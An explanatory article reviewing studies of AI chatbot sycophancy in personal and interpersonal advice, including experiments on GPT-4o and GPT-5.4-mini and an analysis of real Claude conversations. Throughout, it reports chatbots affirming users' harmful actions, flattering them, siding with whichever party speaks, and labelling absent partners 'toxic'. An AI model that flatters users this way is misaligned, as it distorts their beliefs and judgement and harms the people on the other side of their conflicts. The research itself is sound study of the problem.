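Outside the forum posts, these percentages cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave such a reply to 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. It explicitly endorsed nearly half of those 1,432, or about one in ten of all the harmful statements. Most other replies were neutral or helped the user without commenting on the action. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, reports that the models still endorsed more than people did when help without comment also counted as approval. When only explicit approval counted, as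 a share of all replies, two of the 11 models endorsed less often than people did on the advice requests.

#### Whose judgement the models were compared with

One Reddit user asked whether it was wrong to leave bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. The human reply explained that visitors to such parks are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply described the user's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

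Most people would probably agree with the human reply here, but the human baseline also largely measures readers' reactions. According to the preprint, 2,988 of the 3,027 human answers to the advice requests came from Reddit, mostly the top-voted comments, and the other 39 came from professional columnists. Strangers on Reddit don't have to live with the poster afterwards, and they may enjoy a harsh verdict. A friend might well affirm more than 39% of the same actions.

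The forum posts have a 0% baseline because the researchers took only posts whose top comment condemned the poster. A second group of readers would surely acquit a few. Cheng and colleagues report that their results hold with other baselines, including the judgements of paid online workers. The models seem more lenient than people, but the size of the gap depends on which people they are compared with. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so the models tested are now old.

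### Three experiments with 2,405 people

The first two experiments used four dilemmas from the forum in which readers had condemned the poster and GPT-4o had not. Participants imagined being the poster and read either a flattering or a critical reply. The flattering reply was GPT-4o's own. For the critical reply, the researchers had GPT-4o make the human reply's arguments in its own style. The first experiment also varied whether the tone was warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply.

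In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives. It had to resemble one of four types, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without telling them. They then discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

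| Flattering compared with critical advice (seven-point scales) | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people had their own memories of what happened and had often made up their minds already. The effects also showed in people's letters to the other person, in which 75% of those who received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattering advice.

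Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering advice. They rated its quality 9 to 15% higher, trusted the flattering chatbot's competence and integrity more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that chose between these two chatbots by any of those ratings would pick the one that made people less willing to apologise.

Ratings were also a poor guide to how much advice influenced people. Participants gave lower ratings to replies they thought an AI had written, but those replies affected their views of the conflict just as much.

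#### Two extremes

The flattering chatbot was realistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed the users' actions about as often as it did when the researchers gave them the same conversations without special instructions. The critical chatbot was far harsher than either product. Cheng and colleagues explain that they didn't include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval.

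The experiments had neither a neutral chatbot nor a group that received no advice, so they can't show how far flattery moved people from the view they would otherwise have held. The 1.04-point gap could have arisen because praise made people surer of themselves, because criticism made them doubt themselves, or for both reasons.

The critical chatbot in the third experiment had instructions to disapprove of everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong, so it was not truthful either. If half of the participants were mostly in the right, each chatbot took the wrong side half the time. Some participants may have rated the critical one lower because it had judged them unfairly. This objection is weaker for the first two experiments, where the crowd had at least condemned the poster.

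#### Did people notice the flattery?

Stanford's article about the study, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, reports that participants rated the overly agreeable chatbots objective as often as the others. According to the article, this suggests that they couldn't tell when a chatbot was too agreeable.

This claim is based on how participants described their impressions in their own words. In the preprint, 7% of those with the flattering chatbot and 8% of those with the critical one mentioned that it was objective or unbiased. More than nine in ten didn't mention this, so we know little about whether they found the chatbot objective. The preprint calls this a limited exploratory analysis.

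Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says in the Stanford article that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred. Perceived objectivity is some cause for concern, because in the second experiment flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered their adviser objective.

### What could stand in for the truth

A personal conflict involves some facts, such as whether someone told their partner about an art show. But a chatbot gets only one person's account, and that person may leave out that they had promised never to see an ex again. A fact-checker with web access can't discover that promise. Even with a full account, people can disagree about whether the partner had a right to be upset.

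Cheng and colleagues have good reasons to measure users' willingness to apologise, but that measure can't replace checking whether the advice is true. An apology is a good outcome if the user behaved badly, whereas a chatbot that persuades a user to apologise to an abusive partner has done harm.

One alternative is to check whether a model contradicts itself. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used 1,591 pairs of stories, with each pair describing one conflict from opposite sides. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini told both people that they were not in the wrong in 24.6% of the pairs. This test detects a model that sides with whoever is talking, and nobody has to decide who was right. But sometimes neither person is to blame, so a model can be correct to tell both that they were not in the wrong, and a model that always backs the wrong person would pass.

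Another approach is to judge whether the user's claims deserve agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SycoDrift, a benchmark that labels each claim by how valid it is, how much is at stake and how open the question is. A grader can then distinguish appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting. The labels make the standard explicit, but someone still has to assign them.

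Testers could also count how often an advisor considers the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues' flattering chatbot did this in fewer than 10% of its messages, and their critical chatbot did it much more often. Selecting for this would be risky, because a model could learn to add one polite sentence about the other person and still take the user's side.

The most convincing substitute would be for researchers to contact both people some weeks later and ask whether the conflict is over, whether each thinks the outcome was fair and whether the user regrets following the advice. These answers would still be reactions, but they would come after the consequences and include those of the person the chatbot never heard from. Cheng and colleagues measured only people's intentions, immediately after they had read or chatted.

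### Support without a verdict

Someone who has just had a bad argument may want comfort more than a judgement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated a flattering AI higher than a neutral one for emotional support and recognising their strengths. They rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives.

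The researchers also had 500 people briefly try three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. A majority (54.6%) most wanted to continue with the flattering one, and they tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice. So people may prefer a flattering chatbot without believing that it gives the best advice, and a company may misread a thumbs-up as approval of the advice when the user only meant that they felt understood.

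Feeling understood has value, and the people in this research felt better after talking to the flattering AI, but such conversations may also have drawbacks. In the longest of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 1,364 people either had no AI or discussed personal problems with an AI in 12 sessions over three weeks. Those with the flattering AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions afterward than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family.

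These differences are small. The flattering AI had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others or on how willing they were to admit they might be wrong. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so ordinary conversations might have less effect. But three weeks is short compared with how long people may keep using a chatbot.

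A further experiment fits poorly with the *Science* results. Ibrahim and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with a flattering or a neutral AI. After one conversation, the flattering AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Much of the gap in the *Science* experiments may therefore have come from the critical chatbot. This isn't conclusive, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

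#### Economic decisions

Flattering advice can also move people away from their first inclination. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people tasks such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI, which offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it.

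Flattering advice brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. It also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, in tasks with a correct answer. Even one-sided advice contained facts and counterarguments that people hadn't considered, and people may have expected some flattery and discounted it.

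A flattering advisor can thus be better than none, a possibility the *Science* experiments could not test. It is less clear whether this applies to an argument with a partner. An AI can explain how an investment works from general knowledge, but all it knows about the partner is what the user says. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI more flattering, its advice brought people together less, but it still didn't leave them further apart than having no chat did.

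### What happens to ratings when a chatbot flatters less

Naveed and Fain tested a simple remedy. They used a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) to instruct GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it. They compared this version with the model's normal behaviour and with two versions told to please the user.

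| Version of GPT-5.4-mini | Correct on factual questions after repeated pushback | Accepted the user's assumptions without question | Cleared both sides of the same conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| No added instructions | 59.6% | 50.5% | 24.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | 58.8% | 40.7% |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | 71.6% | 62.7% |

The remedy worked on the benchmarks, but users liked it less. In one study, 200 people discussed subjects such as a four-day working week and rated the accuracy-first version lower than the normal one for respect (by 0.78 points on a five-point scale), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52). In a second study, 198 people used the model's feedback to revise emails. The accuracy-first version's harsher feedback made no detectable difference to the quality of the final emails.

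Neither task involved a personal conflict, and the researchers measured accuracy on separate benchmarks rather than in these conversations. The prompt told the model to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and be brief, so people may have disliked the blunt tone more than the disagreement.

The first *Science* experiment suggests that tone has some effect on trust. People trusted the flattering advisor's integrity more, but the gap was smaller when the replies were warm, by an imprecisely estimated 0.57 points. Warmth didn't detectably change how the advice affected people's views of the conflict. A kind but critical advisor might therefore lose less trust and still get people to reconsider. Testing this properly would require varying warmth and agreement separately in live conversations about conflicts.

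#### More flattery doesn't keep raising ratings

In Naveed and Fain's discussions, people did not rate the two flattering versions significantly higher than the normal one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra flattery made people rate the AI as less useful and less enjoyable. They also cite an experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang in which agreement increased trust when it came without flattery.

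Together, these studies suggest that ratings rise as a chatbot goes from critical to about as agreeable as current products, then level off or fall if it becomes even more agreeable. If so, companies would have little reason to make chatbots more flattering, but they would lose approval by making them less flattering, which may be why the problem persists. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and tasks.

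Letting users choose their chatbot is unlikely to solve this on its own, because most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the flattering one even after trying the alternatives. Changes to the model look more promising. According to Stanford's article, the *Science* team found that a model is more critical when it is made to begin its answer with "wait a minute". The article doesn't report how users rated those answers.

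### How users rated disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Unlike participants in experiments, these users chose what to discuss and for how long. Two Anthropic researchers and two from outside the company published the study in January 2026. They had Claude models label the conversations so that nobody had to read users' private messages.

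The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgement with the AI's, or taking over decisions and actions that should reflect their own values. In some conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

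Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, the highest rate of any subject, compared with under 1% for software development. Claude most often put beliefs at risk by validating what the user already thought, and rarely by making something up. These beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, which Claude had no way to check.

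Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average.

The ratings differed when there were signs that harm had actually occurred:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up compared with average |
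|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| The user had acted against their own values | Much lower |
| The user had made a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs | Much lower |

The researchers identified the last two kinds of harm partly by whether users expressed regret. One group of users sent messages that Claude had drafted, and later wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Unsurprisingly, people who regret following advice rate it badly. But people who have come to believe something false usually don't know it, so they may give high ratings to the advice that misled them.

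The link between risk and approval is only a correlation. A user may like a ready-made message because it saves time, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. People who rate replies may also differ from those who don't.

#### Would a reward model remove these answers?

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and applied best-of-n, which selects the answer the reward model scores highest.

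Choosing from more answers had little effect on the share of disempowering ones. In terms of the simple model of selection, the reward was almost uncorrelated with this kind of harm. The reward model sometimes scored a disempowering answer above a better one. The prompts were not typical of real use, but the results suggest that a company can't rely on general training for honesty and harmlessness to remove such advice. It would have to reward answers that leave the judgement to the user, even when the user would prefer a verdict.
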